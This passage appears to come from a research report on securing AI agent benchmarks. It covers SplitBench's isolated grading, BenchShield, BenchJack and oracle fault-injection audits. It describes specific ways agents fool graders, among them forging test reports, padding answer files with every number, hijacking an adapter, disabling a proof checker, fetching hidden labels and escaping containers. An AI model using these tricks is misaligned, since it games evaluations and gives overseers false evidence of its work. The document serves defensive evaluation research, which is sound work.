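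        expected = [item["expected"] for item in test]
        cases.append((inputs, expected))
    return cases          # only the inputs leave the oracle

def judge(expected, returned):
    return returned == expected
```

A *case* is one test, or a group of tests that the original benchmark runs together. The ABS task has 12 tests with 109 inputs, which `plan` groups into four cases. The adapter and oracle for this one task total 560 lines of code.

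The seed is a random number that the operator chooses for each run and keeps secret. If an original test draws random inputs, `plan` generates them from the seed, so an agent that has read the oracle's code still can't predict them. The seed doesn't help with the ABS task, whose inputs are fixed. Everything in SplitBench except the seed and the hidden data can be public.

SplitBench runs each case in its own fresh environment. Houlamy and colleagues found the problem this prevents in a Terminal-Bench task that asks for a file that works as both a Python program and a C program. The original grader runs the Python version and then the compiled C version in the same environment, so the Python version can replace the compiled one with a program that prints the right answer. The SplitBench harness builds the agent's program once, before it releases any inputs, and gives each case its own copy.

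The harness also restricts the agent's code to returning a single value in JSON, a standard text format, up to a set size and with only the fields that the task declares. The harness, not the agent's code, labels each result with its case, so the code can't pass off one result as another. Houlamy and colleagues found that one of their own oracles used a number from the agent's code to decide how much memory to reserve, so a huge number could have exhausted the grading computer's memory. Every oracle now has a memory limit, and if `judge` crashes, the agent fails the case.

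Crashes, timeouts and malformed output in the grading environment also count as failures, because the agent's code could have caused them. This prevents false passes but risks false failures, such as when a correct program runs out of time on a slow machine. If the container software itself breaks down, the attempt gets no verdict, much like a null result in LoopSkill.

### Converting existing benchmarks

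Houlamy and colleagues tried to convert every task in two public benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE v1.1, and succeeded with 180 of 202.

| Outcome | Terminal-Bench | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Converted | 68 | 112 |
| Needs special privileges or system folders | 5 | 0 |
| Result is a running service | 3 | 0 |
| Result lies outside any folder the harness could capture | 2 | 0 |
| Sets a speed target | 4 | 0 |
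| Other reasons, such as size or a faulty reference solution | 7 | 1 |

The capture step saves only files, so it can't preserve a running service. SplitBench also can't grade speed, because the harness would have to measure it in an environment that the agent's code controls. The near-perfect rate for DeepSWE is therefore weak evidence about benchmarks of databases or web servers.

The DeepSWE figure also depends on an exception for regression tests, which check that existing features still work. Most of the tasks include these tests, sometimes thousands, and converting each one would have taken a lot of work. So 87 of the 112 conversions accept the original test program's pass/fail report, which the agent's code can forge. The oracle still compares values for the new feature, so a forged report isn't enough to pass. But an agent that added the feature and broke something else could hide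 the damage by forging the report.

Claude Opus 5.5 did the conversions. One agent, the converter, rewrote each task's grading, and a second agent, the reviewer, looked for ways to break the result. They repeated this until the reviewer approved. The reviewer raised problems in 173 of the 180 conversions, including at least one security problem in 67.

Before admitting a conversion, the harness ran four kinds of known-answer controls through both SplitBench and the original grader:

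| Submission | Required result | Equivalent for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Both graders pass it | A working pipeline |
| Unchanged files | Both graders fail it | No net table |
| Plausible wrong solution | Both graders agree | A pipeline that ignores refunds |
| Attack on the grading | SplitBench fails it | Code that rewrites the test results |

If the original grader accepts a wrong solution, the converted task has to accept it too, because the rule for wrong solutions is meant to preserve the original grader's verdicts rather than correct them.

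The converters prepared 429 attacks, of which the original graders accepted 230 and SplitBench accepted none. SplitBench's result is weak evidence of its security, because Houlamy and colleagues admitted a conversion only after it had rejected all its attacks. The 230 accepted attacks are more informative, because they show that an agent that tries to tamper with the original benchmarks can often succeed, though they don't show how often agents try.

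At public prices, the two agents' work cost about $3,000 in total, with a median of about $10 per task and a mean of roughly $17. These figures exclude the agents that coordinated the work and the revisions made after Houlamy and colleagues changed their conversion rules.

The converter and the reviewer used the same model, so they may have overlooked the same mistakes. Later tests exposed two bad conversions that the reviewer had approved. In one task, the agent must set up a server, but the converted version didn't grade the server. In the chess task, a comment in the oracle's code revealed the expected answer. Houlamy and colleagues acknowledge that a careful human reader would have noticed both. They recommend that anyone who adopts SplitBench without running similar attacks have a person review each conversion.

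### Agreement with the original graders

Two agents, one using Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the other GPT 6.1 Sol, attempted all 180 tasks as a check on whether converting the tasks changed how honest work is graded. Each agent made two attempts per task under the original grader and two under the converted one. The grader not used in an attempt then judged a copy of the same files. Five tasks were unsuitable because their original tests check something that a copy of the files doesn't preserve, such as a running server.

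The graders agreed on 1,356 of the remaining 1,374 comparisons (98.7%). The agents passed about 73% of their attempts, and two graders passing attempts at random at that rate would agree only about 60% of the time.

Of the 18 disagreements, 12 arose because the agent had changed the test files or added tests that didn't compile. SplitBench restores the original tests, while the original grader runs whatever the agent left. In another five, the original grader counted crashed tests as passed. The last involved a program whose behavior varied from run to run.

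The 98.7% agreement rate excludes seven submissions by GPT 6.1 Sol that two conversions mistakenly rejected outright because the files included symbolic links (pointers to other files). Counting all seven as disagreements would lower the graders' agreement rate to 98.2%.

The agents also passed similar numbers of tasks when they worked under SplitBench from the start:

| Agent's model | Original grader, two runs | SplitBench, two runs |
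|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 121 and 120 | 118 and 125 |
| GPT 6.1 Sol | 142 and 142 | 140 and 134 |

GPT 6.1 Sol did slightly worse under SplitBench. This could be chance, or it could be because SplitBench turns off web search and discards software installed outside the task's folders.

### Attackers who could read the grading code

The attacks in the admission tests came from the agents that had built the conversions. For a harder test, Houlamy and colleagues told another agent, also running Claude Opus 5.5, to get a passing verdict without solving the task. It made two attempts per task, one with only a description of SplitBench's design and one with the adapter and the oracle's code as well. It never had the hidden data. The model's own safeguards stopped 53 of the 360 attempts.

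| Result | Design only | Grading code too |
|---|---|---|
| Completed attempts | 139 | 168 |
| Rejected | 117 (84%) | 126 (75%) |
| Passed through weak original tests | 14 | 33 |
| Passed with published answers | 7 | 5 |
| Passed with a faked implementation | 0 | 3 |
| Passed through a conversion error | 1 | 1 |
| Passed through a flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 |

Most of the successful attacks exploited tests that incorrect work could pass. One Terminal-Bench task is to count the tokens in a dataset, but the test checks only whether the right number appears somewhere in the answer file. The attacker submitted a file containing every number below ten million. Requiring the file to contain exactly one number would fix this. A DeepSWE task requires a program that stays within a memory limit, and its test relies partly on a line the program prints about its own memory use. The harness should measure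 memory use from outside the program.

Such weak tests affected 34 of the 180 tasks. The original graders passed 40 of the 47 submissions and rejected the other seven for reasons unrelated to the attack. SplitBench reproduces these false passes because it keeps the original tests.

On 20 of the 34 tasks, only the attacker with the grading code succeeded. SplitBench lets authors publish that code, but doing so probably makes weak tests easier to find. The comparison isn't quite even, since the safeguards stopped 41 attempts by the attacker without the code and only 12 by the one with it.

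The passes with published answers were possible because both benchmarks' tests are public, which no framework can undo.

In the three faked implementations, the agent's code took over the adapter and produced acceptable values without doing what the task required. One task was to make a library reject text that contains line breaks. The attacker left the library unchanged and replaced the adapter's function with one that reported a rejection when it found line breaks. The oracle checks the values but can't determine which code produced them. The original grader rejected all three submissions, but only because the attacker had written them for SplitBench's adapter. A stricter test might help, as might a reviewer who reads the submitted code, which the harness keeps.

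The attacker found no flaw in SplitBench in 307 completed attempts, but the true success rate of such an attacker could still be about 1% (3 ÷ 307, the approximation used for ArrivalBench). The result also covers only permitted attacks. Houlamy and colleagues told the attacker not to escape its container or attack the network components, because the safeguards would otherwise have stopped it. They reviewed those parts of the code themselves. SplitBench runs on Docker, a common container program, and an agent that broke out of its container could defeat the whole design. In OpenAI's evaluations in July 2026, agents escaped a container by exploiting a known flaw in the Linux operating system.

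Houlamy and colleagues ran the same attacker against the original graders, but safeguards stopped 264 of the 360 attempts. Of the 96 that finished, 71 fooled the original grader, and SplitBench rejected 55 of those 71. The sample is too small and selective to estimate a general rejection rate, but it suggests that SplitBench blocks many attacks that its admission tests did not include.

### Harbor's separate verifier and the Rewardkit Worker

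Harbor, whose task format both benchmarks use, offers simpler forms of separation. In its separate mode, Harbor builds the tests into the second container's image and copies in one designated output folder and the files that the task declares. According to Harbor, the author can also install the grader's software in this image in advance, which avoids false failures caused by package installation errors.

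This mode suits data pipelines because their results often sit in a database that runs in its own container. Harbor can stop the agent's container, export the database and pass the export to the grader. Stopping the agent's container first keeps leftover processes from changing the tables during the export. For the shop, the grader would only have to compare two tables.

According to Harbor's documentation, an author can trust such an export only if the agent could not run its own code in the database's container. In a task with several steps, only the last step has the full protection, because the agent's container keeps running until then. An export made inside the agent's own container is no more trustworthy than any other file the agent produced.

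The separate mode is weaker when the grader has to run the agent's program. DeepSWE's original grader uses this mode, but it applies the agent's changes in the second container, next to the tests and their answers. Houlamy and colleagues cite an experiment in which Zeng and colleagues moved the grader into a separate container and repeatedly strengthened it. An attacker that could read the grader still succeeded in 63% of its attempts. The tasks and the attacker were different, so this rate can't be compared directly with the 25% in SplitBench's test.

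In October 2026, Harbor's developers proposed a further safeguard, the Rewardkit Worker. It is part of Rewardkit, which Harbor describes as a Python package that runs an author's grading criteria and writes the score to a file. With the Worker, the grader runs submitted code under a user account that has few permissions and can't read the answers or write the score. Terminal-Bench has begun to adopt the Worker.

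| Method | Where the agent's program runs during grading | What protects the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harbor, shared | The container where the agent worked | Nothing by default |
| Harbor, separate | A second container | Nothing, once the program runs there |
| Harbor with the Worker | The grader's container, as a restricted user | File permissions |
| SplitBench | A fresh container for each case | The answers are never in the container |

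With the Worker, the safety of the answers depends on the container's operating system and on the author setting the permissions correctly. The test cases also share one container. According to the Worker's design document, a grader is still easy to fool if it relies on the exit code, the number a program returns to signal success or failure. However, an author can add the Worker to an existing grader without writing a separate adapter and oracle, and its protection may be enough for a benchmark of honest agents.

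### BenchShield

In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) estimated how much separation helps with real attacks. People labeled 456 agent runs from three public benchmarks and found cheating in 314 of them. The sample includes runs in which someone had prompted the agent to cheat, so it doesn't show how often agents normally cheat.

The researchers then traced each attack and asked whether a particular safeguard would have made it impossible. A separate grading environment would have closed the route in 82% to 95% of the vulnerable tasks, depending on which of four weaknesses the attack used:

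- The agent could see something hidden.
- It could change something that belonged to the grader.
- It could pass undeclared material to the grader.
- The score could come from a source that the agent controlled.

These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, since an agent that found one route closed might have tried another.

No form of isolation helped when the grader treated a failure as a pass. The original grader did this in five DeepSWE comparisons, where it passed tests that had crashed. SplitBench avoids this fault by counting every crash as a failure. Isolation also didn't help when the tests accepted work that didn't do what the task was meant to require.

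BenchShield itself is a monitoring system that tries to catch what isolation misses. Before a run, it searches the task's files for possible routes of attack. During the run, it records which files and data pass between the agent and the grader, and language models review the parts that need interpretation. It returns one of four verdicts, separately from the task's score:

- *Checked:* the run passed all the checks that apply to the task.
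- *VectorExposed:* the task has a weakness, but there is no evidence that the agent used it.
- *AgentViolation:* the agent tried or used a forbidden route.
- *Inconclusive:* the evidence is missing or contradictory.

In a test on 144 runs, BenchShield reached one of the first three verdicts in 126 cases and was inconclusive in the rest. It was right in 121 cases, which is 96% of those verdicts and 84% of all runs. It never classified a deliberate attack as *Checked*, but it wrongly flagged three of 50 honest runs on vulnerable tasks. A language model given the transcript but not BenchShield's records was right 36% of the time. The full review costs $5 to $10 per run, so an operator might reserve it for important results, such as the top of a leaderboard.

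Zheng and colleagues describe two successful attacks on tasks that had an isolated grader. In one, an agent that had to match customer records downloaded the hidden labels from the task's public repository and converted them into a correct answer file. SplitBench's network restrictions could prevent this, unless the task needs access to the site that hosts the labels.

In the other, an agent had to prove a theorem in a language that a program can check. The agent's file switched off part of the checking program, which then accepted an invalid proof. The attacker in SplitBench's test did much the same on a proof task from Terminal-Bench, and SplitBench accepted the submission because the original test checked only that the file compiled and contained certain text. To fix this, the task's author has to decide which settings a submission may change and reject any file that changes others.

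## τ-bench: testing the grader by putting faults into it

A grader can also give wrong verdicts when nobody attacks it. Chen found such a fault in the scoring function of τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves the simulated customers of a shop or an airline. In Chen's experiments, the fault raised the measured success rate from 65.5% to 94.3%. To see whether routine tests could catch such faults, Chen then built 21 faulty oracles and ran the same eight checks on each.

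In τ-bench, a language model plays a customer, who might ask to move a booking to another flight. The agent talks to the customer, must follow the company's written rules, and changes the database through tools. Each task comes with a list of reference actions, the tool calls that solve it. The grader passes the agent if the database ends in the state these actions would produce and the agent's replies contain the required text.

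### A database left in the wrong state

The oracle compares two versions of the database by computing a *hash* of each, a short code that is practically certain to differ if the contents differ. It hashes the database as the agent left it, then resets the database, performs the reference actions on it and hashes it again. The verdict is correct, but the oracle never restores the agent's version.

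Suppose a customer wants to move a booking from a morning flight to an evening flight, and the agent says goodbye without changing anything:

| Step | What happens | Booking in the database afterwards | Database verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The conversation ends | Morning | None yet |
| 2 | The oracle compares the agent's result (morning) with the reference result (evening) | Evening | Fail, correctly |
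| 3 | A harness calls the oracle again, which now compares evening with evening | Evening | Pass, wrongly |

τ-bench's own runner uses the verdict from step 2 and doesn't read the database again, so this defect doesn't affect its scores. Step 3 happened in Chen's harness, which scored each conversation separately after it had ended. Chen therefore describes the error as an integration failure, with the side effect in τ-bench and the second reading in the harness.

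The repair is short. In this simplified illustration, which leaves out the check of the agent's replies, the faulty version would lack the saved copy and the `finally` block:

```python
def database_matches(env):
    saved = deepcopy(env.database)
    actual = hash_of(env.database)
    try:
        env.reset_database()
        for action in env.reference_actions:
            env.perform(action)
        return actual == hash_of(env.database)
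    finally:
        env.database = saved
```

Python runs the `finally` block even if a reference action crashes. If the environment also keeps a log of the agent's actions, the repair has to remove the reference actions from that log.

### Correcting 4,320 conversations

Chen originally collected the conversations to study whether the customer's language affects the results. They covered 30 retail tasks in English and Chinese, with six models playing the customer, four serving as the agent, and three repetitions of each combination. The models' provider offers no way to reproduce a conversation exactly, so Chen couldn't recreate them by rerunning the tasks.

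Chen replayed every recorded tool call on a clean database and compared the final state with the reference state. All 33,402 tool responses matched the recorded ones character for character, which is strong evidence that the replay reconstructed what the agents had done.

After the correction, the number of conversations that passed the database check fell from 4,194 to 2,883. Overall success, which also requires the right text in the replies, fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. On this overall measure, 1,244 conversations changed from passing to failing, and none changed from failing to passing.

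| Agent | Success before | Success after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% | −33.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% | −24.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% | −24.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% | −33.1 |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from first place to third, and Qwen3.7-Plus took the lead. The old lead of 0.28 points was well within the margin of error, and so is Qwen3.7-Plus's new lead of 1.2 points over Qwen3.8-Max. There is stronger evidence that both Qwen models now rank above DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, by 8.8 and 7.6 points respectively, but only for these 30 tasks and this provider.

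The old ranking contained almost no information about the agents' work on the database. The second reading compared the reference state with itself, so it would pass any conversation that had ended normally. The 137 conversations that reached the step limit never went through the faulty code, and the replay reproduced all their verdicts. The old scores therefore depended mainly on whether an agent finished within the step limit and used the required words.

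### Eight checks for an oracle

Five of Chen's eight checks are invariants about the environment's state, which must hold for every task. The other three are known-answer controls.

| Check | Requirement | Example with the booking |
|---|---|---|
| No side effects | A call to the oracle leaves the graded state unchanged | The booking is still on the morning flight after grading |
| Repeatability | Two calls give the same verdict and leave the same state | The oracle doesn't fail the agent once and then pass it |
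| Order independence | The verdict doesn't depend on which conversations the oracle graded earlier | Grading another customer first makes no difference |
| Crash safety | If the oracle crashes, it restores the state and reports the error | A failed reference action doesn't leave the database half changed |
| Stable final state | After the conversation, the environment holds the agent's result and no added actions | The log contains no flight change that the agent didn't make |
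| Empty work | The oracle fails an agent that does nothing, or only claims to have done the work | "Your flight is changed" doesn't pass without a changed booking |
| Reference solution | The oracle passes the reference actions | Moving the booking to the evening flight passes |
| Accepted variants | The oracle accepts permitted spellings of the required text | "$1,200" passes where the answer says "$1200" |

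The invariants and the controls are both necessary. An oracle that always passes the agent can satisfy every invariant by leaving the database unchanged, so only a control will expose it. τ-bench's oracle had the opposite fault, because its first verdict was correct but had a harmful side effect. A single test with the reference solution would not have revealed the problem.

Chen recommends running at least the repeatability and final-state checks automatically whenever someone changes a harness. Neither check requires a language model or a human reviewer, and either check would have exposed the defect in τ-bench.

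*Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) had already criticized *τ-bench* for counting empty responses as successes. According to the blog post *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks. This is a different problem from the missing restore. If the airline's rules forbid what the customer wants, the reference solution may leave the database unchanged, so an agent can pass by doing nothing, even if it never understood the rules. An author should therefore run the control with empty work on tasks that require a change to the database, and publish the do-nothing score as a baseline for the other tasks.

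The control with the reference solution can also miss errors. The oracle computes the expected state from the reference actions, so those actions will normally pass even if they are wrong or the task makes no sense. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports scores on a cleaned subset of the airline tasks, partly because some of the originals refer to dates in the past, which makes the requested actions impossible. None of the eight checks tests for errors in the task text.

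### Twenty-one faulty oracles

To measure what the checks can detect, Chen adapted *mutation testing*, in which software testers put small faults into a program and see whether its tests catch them. Chen put the faults into the oracle itself. Researchers rarely use mutation testing to evaluate oracles. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of 83 studies of oracles built with language models, found that only 13 tested whether the oracle caught injected faults. Most of the 83 compared the oracle with another that they assumed was correct.

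The 21 faulty versions fall into seven classes. Chen tried each version on τ-bench's retail tasks, its airline tasks and a small artificial domain written for the purpose, making 63 combinations.

Changing a line of code doesn't always change what a program does, so Chen ran test inputs through each faulty oracle and the correct one, and counted a combination as separable only if the two behaved differently. The checks detected 54 of the 57 separable combinations. They also flagged two of the six unresolved combinations, which gives 56 of 63 if all of them count.

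| Injected fault | Separable combinations | Detected | Check needed to detect every version caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never restores the database | 9 | 9 | Empty work |
| Restores it only if nothing crashes | 9 | 9 | Crash safety |
| Doesn't restore the log of actions | 9 | 9 | No single check |
| Gives verdicts that depend on the order of grading | 9 | 9 | Order independence |
| Always passes the agent | 9 | 6 | Empty work |
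| Ignores the database | 7 | 7 | Empty work |
| Rejects permitted spellings | 5 | 5 | Accepted variants |

Four of the eight checks, including the final-state check that fires on τ-bench's real defect, were not essential for any class of fault, because other checks happened to catch the same faults. This overlap is useful because two independent detections are more convincing than one, but it also means the suite covers fewer kinds of fault than one might expect from eight checks.

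All three misses involved the same faulty version of the oracle, once in each setting. This version hides its own crashes. The crash-safety check provokes an error in the oracle, then tests whether the error surfaces and the database is intact. Because no error surfaced, the check recorded "not applicable" and did not flag the version. Chen groups this version with the oracles that always pass the agent, so it presumably turns a crash into a pass. A simple remedy would be to treat a provoked error that never surfaces as a violation.

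The checks raised no false alarm on the repaired oracle in any setting. This is limited evidence, because the retail and airline tasks share one scoring program and Chen wrote the artificial domain. A correct oracle with a different design might still set off an alarm.

### Faults in the graded work

Injecting faults into an oracle shows whether the checks around it work, but not which wrong solutions a working oracle would accept. An author can find those solutions by leaving the oracle unchanged and corrupting the work it grades, as Kothari did with deliberately broken pipelines and SplitBench's converters did with plausible wrong solutions.

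*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) used this method on tasks that span several computer applications. Its framework changed a value at one step of a run and then looked for any sign of the error, such as a failed check at a later step or a different final outcome. Of 17,857 such changes, 5,929 (33%) went undetected. Some of the undetected changes may have been harmless, so the 33% isn't a rate of false passes.

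In the same work, 76 of the 135 final checks that the framework had accepted referred only to values computed during the run. Like the check on the shop's total of 90, these checks can accept wrong values that are consistent with one another, so the researchers tied the final checks to known correct values.

*Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) describes the general mechanism. If a fault changes the measured value and the expected value in the same proportion, the two still agree, and the test can't detect the fault. An oracle avoids this by taking its expected value from a source that the fault can't affect. τ-bench's second reading is an extreme case, because both sides of the comparison came from the reference solution.

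### A benchmark where the checks did not work

Chen also tried the suite on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps, but couldn't get a usable result. The reference-solution control needs a final state known to be correct. AppWorld creates that state only inside its own run loop, and an outside harness can't rebuild it from the recorded calls to the apps. Three of the 21 tasks Chen had set aside for testing seemed usable at first, but only because the reconstruction was faulty. Chen therefore reports no detection rate for AppWorld.

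The evidence comes from one real benchmark and one author, who designed both the checks and the faults. Using the method elsewhere requires a harness that can create a fresh environment, read its state, call the oracle and replace the oracle's code. Correcting old scores by replay requires recorded tool calls that can run again on a database the harness can reset. Chen has published the suite and the frozen records, and others can recompute the results offline.

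### Audits of stored records and of tools

Two related audits examine parts of a benchmark that these checks leave out. Gao and Zhou (2026), in *Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?*, started from the records of completed runs and asked whether they support the reported score. Using a fixed checklist, they labeled each record as supporting the claimed outcome, contradicting it or leaving it undecided. With P supporting records and U undecided ones among N in total, the supported score lies between

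P/N and (P + U)/N

On the retail tasks of τ³-bench, a later member of the τ-bench family, the reported score was 77.0%, but the records supported only 70.7% to 71.0%. In 24 of 300 records, the verdict didn't match the evidence. On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, the reported score was 61.0%, but the records supported only a range from 15.9% to 65.9%, because half of them didn't show the phone's final state clearly enough to tell whether the task had succeeded.

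*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) treats undecidable cases more strictly, requiring its verifier to withhold credit and note what evidence is missing. On AndroidWorld, that rule would give a single figure of 15.9%, which is easier to publish than a range but counts gaps in the records against the agent.

Gao and Zhou found AppWorld's reported 73.3% fully supported, although Chen's method didn't work there. Both results can hold because a stored record can show what happened in a run without supplying a reference state for testing the oracle. An audit of the records could probably have caught Chen's scoring error, because the saved tool calls contradicted 1,244 of the passes, but it wouldn't show how the oracle behaves on faults that haven't yet occurred.

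In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) audited the tools that agents use. They turned each tool's documentation into a set of testable statements, called a *contract*, and compared it with what the tool did. They confirmed seven defects across 34 tools from four benchmarks, plus one fault in a grader.

An oracle can miss an error that affects both the agent and the reference solution. In τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, the tool for canceling a reservation never frees the seats. The oracle compares the agent's database with one produced by the reference actions, but both runs use the same tool. The seats stay reserved in both databases, so the comparison doesn't reveal the error.

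Another τ²-bench tool adds mobile data to a phone line. Its documentation requires the line to be active, but someone had disabled the code that checks this. Bellibatlu and colleagues built 1,120 sequences of actions that suspend a line, add data and then reactivate it. The oracle passed all of them with the faulty tool and none once the tool was repaired. But none of the benchmark's reference solutions adds data to a suspended line, and the audit doesn't show how often agents do. The audit therefore gives no reason to correct any published score.

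The clearest case is MedAgentBench, where agents work with simulated patient records. When an agent submits a change, the tool returns the message "executed successfully", but no code changes the record. The grader relies on that message and the contents of the request. MedAgentBench's designers disclosed this simplification in their paper, but the agent gets no warning, so if it rereads the record, it will find its change missing. The score can show whether an agent wrote the correct request, but not whether it would notice a failed change.

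Bellibatlu and colleagues also tested their checker with injected faults, and the results were much worse than Chen's. It detected 11 of 51 faults in real tools, missed 33 and couldn't evaluate the other seven. Part of the gap comes from how the two studies counted misses. For 29 of the 33, no test input revealed a change in the tool's behavior, and Chen's method would probably have set such cases aside as unresolved. Excluding those 29 and the seven it couldn't evaluate, the checker detected 11 of 15.

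In a small artificial domain, they also used a program that changes code automatically, without regard to the faults their checker was built to find. The checker missed 225 of the 229 cases in which a change affected a tool's behavior. Chen wrote all 21 faulty oracles by hand and reports no comparable test with automatic changes, so the 54 detections out of 57 provide little evidence about faults Chen didn't think of.

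## BenchJack and other automated reviews of evaluation harnesses

Chen's eight checks can expose a faulty oracle, but someone has to connect them to each harness. BenchJack, a program from the University of California, Berkeley, automates adversarial review by directing a coding agent to find a way to score highly on a benchmark without solving any of its tasks. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report that it reached near-perfect scores on nine of the ten well-known benchmarks they tried.

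### From source code to an unearned score

BenchJack starts from the benchmark's code repository, which often includes the grading scripts and sometimes the expected answers. The reviewing agent, Claude Code in the published tests, works in three stages:

1. *Mapping.* It locates the scripts that start an evaluation, the scoring functions, the task files and the tested agent's environment. It notes every point where something the tested agent produced enters the grader.
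2. *Forming hypotheses.* It compares this map with eight known classes of fault. For each suspected fault it records the file and line, the severity and the affected tasks. Ordinary code scanners help, for instance by flagging places where a grader executes text that it receives.
3. *Confirming them.* It writes a mock agent that relies on the suspected faults and runs it through the benchmark's official entry point.

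The mock agent may use only the information and actions available to a model during a real evaluation, and it may not alter the benchmark beforehand. If it still gets a high score, the fault is real. Wang, Li and colleagues chose this proof because a score is much easier to verify than a written claim about a fault.

They also turned the eight classes into a checklist of 30 questions for benchmark authors. The table gives a main remedy for each class.

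| Fault class | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The agent and the oracle share an environment | Run the oracle elsewhere, on copies of the agent's files |
| The agent can reach the answers | Keep reference answers out of its files and restrict its network access |
| The oracle executes submitted text | Treat submissions as data and check their format |
| A submission can instruct a language model that grades it | Mark off the submission clearly and cross-check the score with fixed rules |
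| Text matching is too loose | Require exact or nearly exact matches for short answers |
| The scoring logic has gaps | Submit empty work to every task and investigate any points it earns |
| The oracle trusts reports that the agent can influence | Compute the verdict outside the agent's environment |
| The agent has unnecessary permissions | Grant only what the task needs |

The checklist counts any points given for an empty submission as a fault. This is too strict for some tasks, including some in τ-bench, where doing nothing can be correct.

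AgentBench, a collection of quite different tasks, was the only benchmark on which BenchJack stayed below 90%, though it passed all of the database tasks. Shared environments and trusted reports did the most damage. Each made the attack possible on four of the ten benchmarks without any work on individual tasks.

BenchJack listed 219 faults in all. A successful attack confirms only the faults it uses, and some of the others may be harmless on their own. The scores also don't show how often tested agents cheat.

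### Repairing the harness and attacking it again

A second coding agent, also running Claude Code, receives the successful attack and the list of faults and changes the harness to block them. BenchJack then reviews the repaired version and tries to write a new attack.

After one round of repairs, nearly all the original attacks failed, but BenchJack often found new ones. The share of tasks it could pass fell by more than half on only four benchmarks: AgentBench, OSWorld, SWE-bench Pro and WebArena. After three rounds, that share was below 10% on all four, and zero on OSWorld and WebArena.

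The repairs to the other six, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, left large gaps. Wang, Li and colleagues blame basic design choices, such as running the agent's code and the grader in one process, which need a redesign like SplitBench's rather than another patch. But the kind of fault alone doesn't determine whether a patch will work, because SWE-bench Pro also had a shared environment and its repairs largely held.

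Terminal-Bench may also be repairable. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an automated loop that repairs both the grading code and the boundary through which the agent's output reaches that code, and checks that legitimate solutions can still pass. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) reports that the loop lowered Claude Opus 5's success rate in attacking Terminal-Bench from 69.9% to 12.1%.

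A result of zero means only that one reviewer found nothing more. Rajan had two language models attack the same 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with the same prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 found a wrong solution that passed the tests on 22.4% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on an average of 57.8%. A solution counted as wrong if it behaved differently from the reference fix on at least one input, so some may be valid alternatives. Counting only differences on inputs that the bug report describes, the newer model's rate was 21.8%.

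Repairs can also turn false passes into false failures. Rajan asked a language model to write new tests that would block known wrong solutions. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) rejected the reference solution. In a run that did not filter these tests, another model judged that seven of eight tasks had been repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair.

These mistakes are easy to catch with two known-answer controls, since a useful new test must accept the reference solution and reject the wrong one. Rajan later applied both controls to 324 wrong solutions from a public set of training data and obtained working tests for 290.

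Searching for attacks misses some grader faults. Rajan also injected errors into the reference outputs of 40 scientific tasks, for example by scaling the numbers or shuffling rows. Five graders accepted clearly wrong outputs, and earlier one-attempt attacks had exploited none of the five. An attacker looks for a shortcut to a pass, so it may never try a number that is 30% too large.

### Looking for tasks that reject correct work

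BenchJack looks for false passes. An author also needs to find false failures, which no attack will reveal. Auto Benchmark Audit, presented by Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, examines each task for three kinds of problem:

- *Instructions:* the task text leaves out or contradicts something an agent needs to know.
- *Environment:* the container lacks a program or file that the task requires.
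- *Grading:* the tests reject valid solutions, accept wrong ones or contain a wrong answer.

One agent gathers a task's files into a standard form. A second agent, running Claude Opus 4.7, inspects them and reports each problem with its evidence, severity and a suggested fix. It can also read transcripts of earlier runs.

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues applied the method to 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and the auditing agent reported a major problem in 25.7% of the tasks. The rate was lowest for mathematics (13.2%) and coding (14.1%) and highest for safety and alignment (42.2%), where grading often depends on a language model or a detailed rubric.

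These are the agent's own reports, and people checked only a small sample. Reviewers fully confirmed 73% of 56 major findings and at least partly confirmed 91%. With so few findings, the true rate of full confirmation could be anywhere from about 60% to 83%. The sample also came from only 12 prominent benchmarks, so it is weak evidence about the other 156. When the agent could read transcripts, reviewers fully confirmed 23 of 25 major findings on SWE-bench Verified.

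The most convincing check compared the audit with fixes that Terminal-Bench 2's maintainers had proposed without seeing it. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues excluded four simple fixes and counted 21 separate problems among the rest. The auditing agent had identified 14 of these exactly and another three in part.

Removing the flagged tasks reportedly raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. This is weaker evidence that the tasks were faulty, because removing any group of difficult tasks would raise the average.

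### BenchGuard and the reference solution

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler approach, a program called BenchGuard. It gives a language model the task text, the reference solution, the grading script and the environment's settings in one prompt and asks it to find where they disagree. In one case, the task instructions specified one data file, but the reference solution read another. In another, the instructions asked for chemical formulas in a standard notation, but the grader checked for drug names.

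Both examples come from ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks. BenchGuard's review found 12 faults that the benchmark's developers confirmed, although they and nine subject experts had already validated the tasks in several rounds. This count doesn't measure how many faults the review missed.

Tu and colleagues had five language models review 50 bioinformatics tasks from BIXBench. Experts had revised 17 of these tasks, correcting 24 separate problems. Together, the models identified 20 of the 24 exactly, while the best single model identified 13. The full review cost less than $15.

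The five models also produced 383 reports, many of them duplicates. The researchers judged that 24 of the 272 reports that matched no expert correction described likely faults, covering five distinct problems. One was a reference solution that silently dropped two samples. All five models had reported this, but the expert revision had not addressed it.

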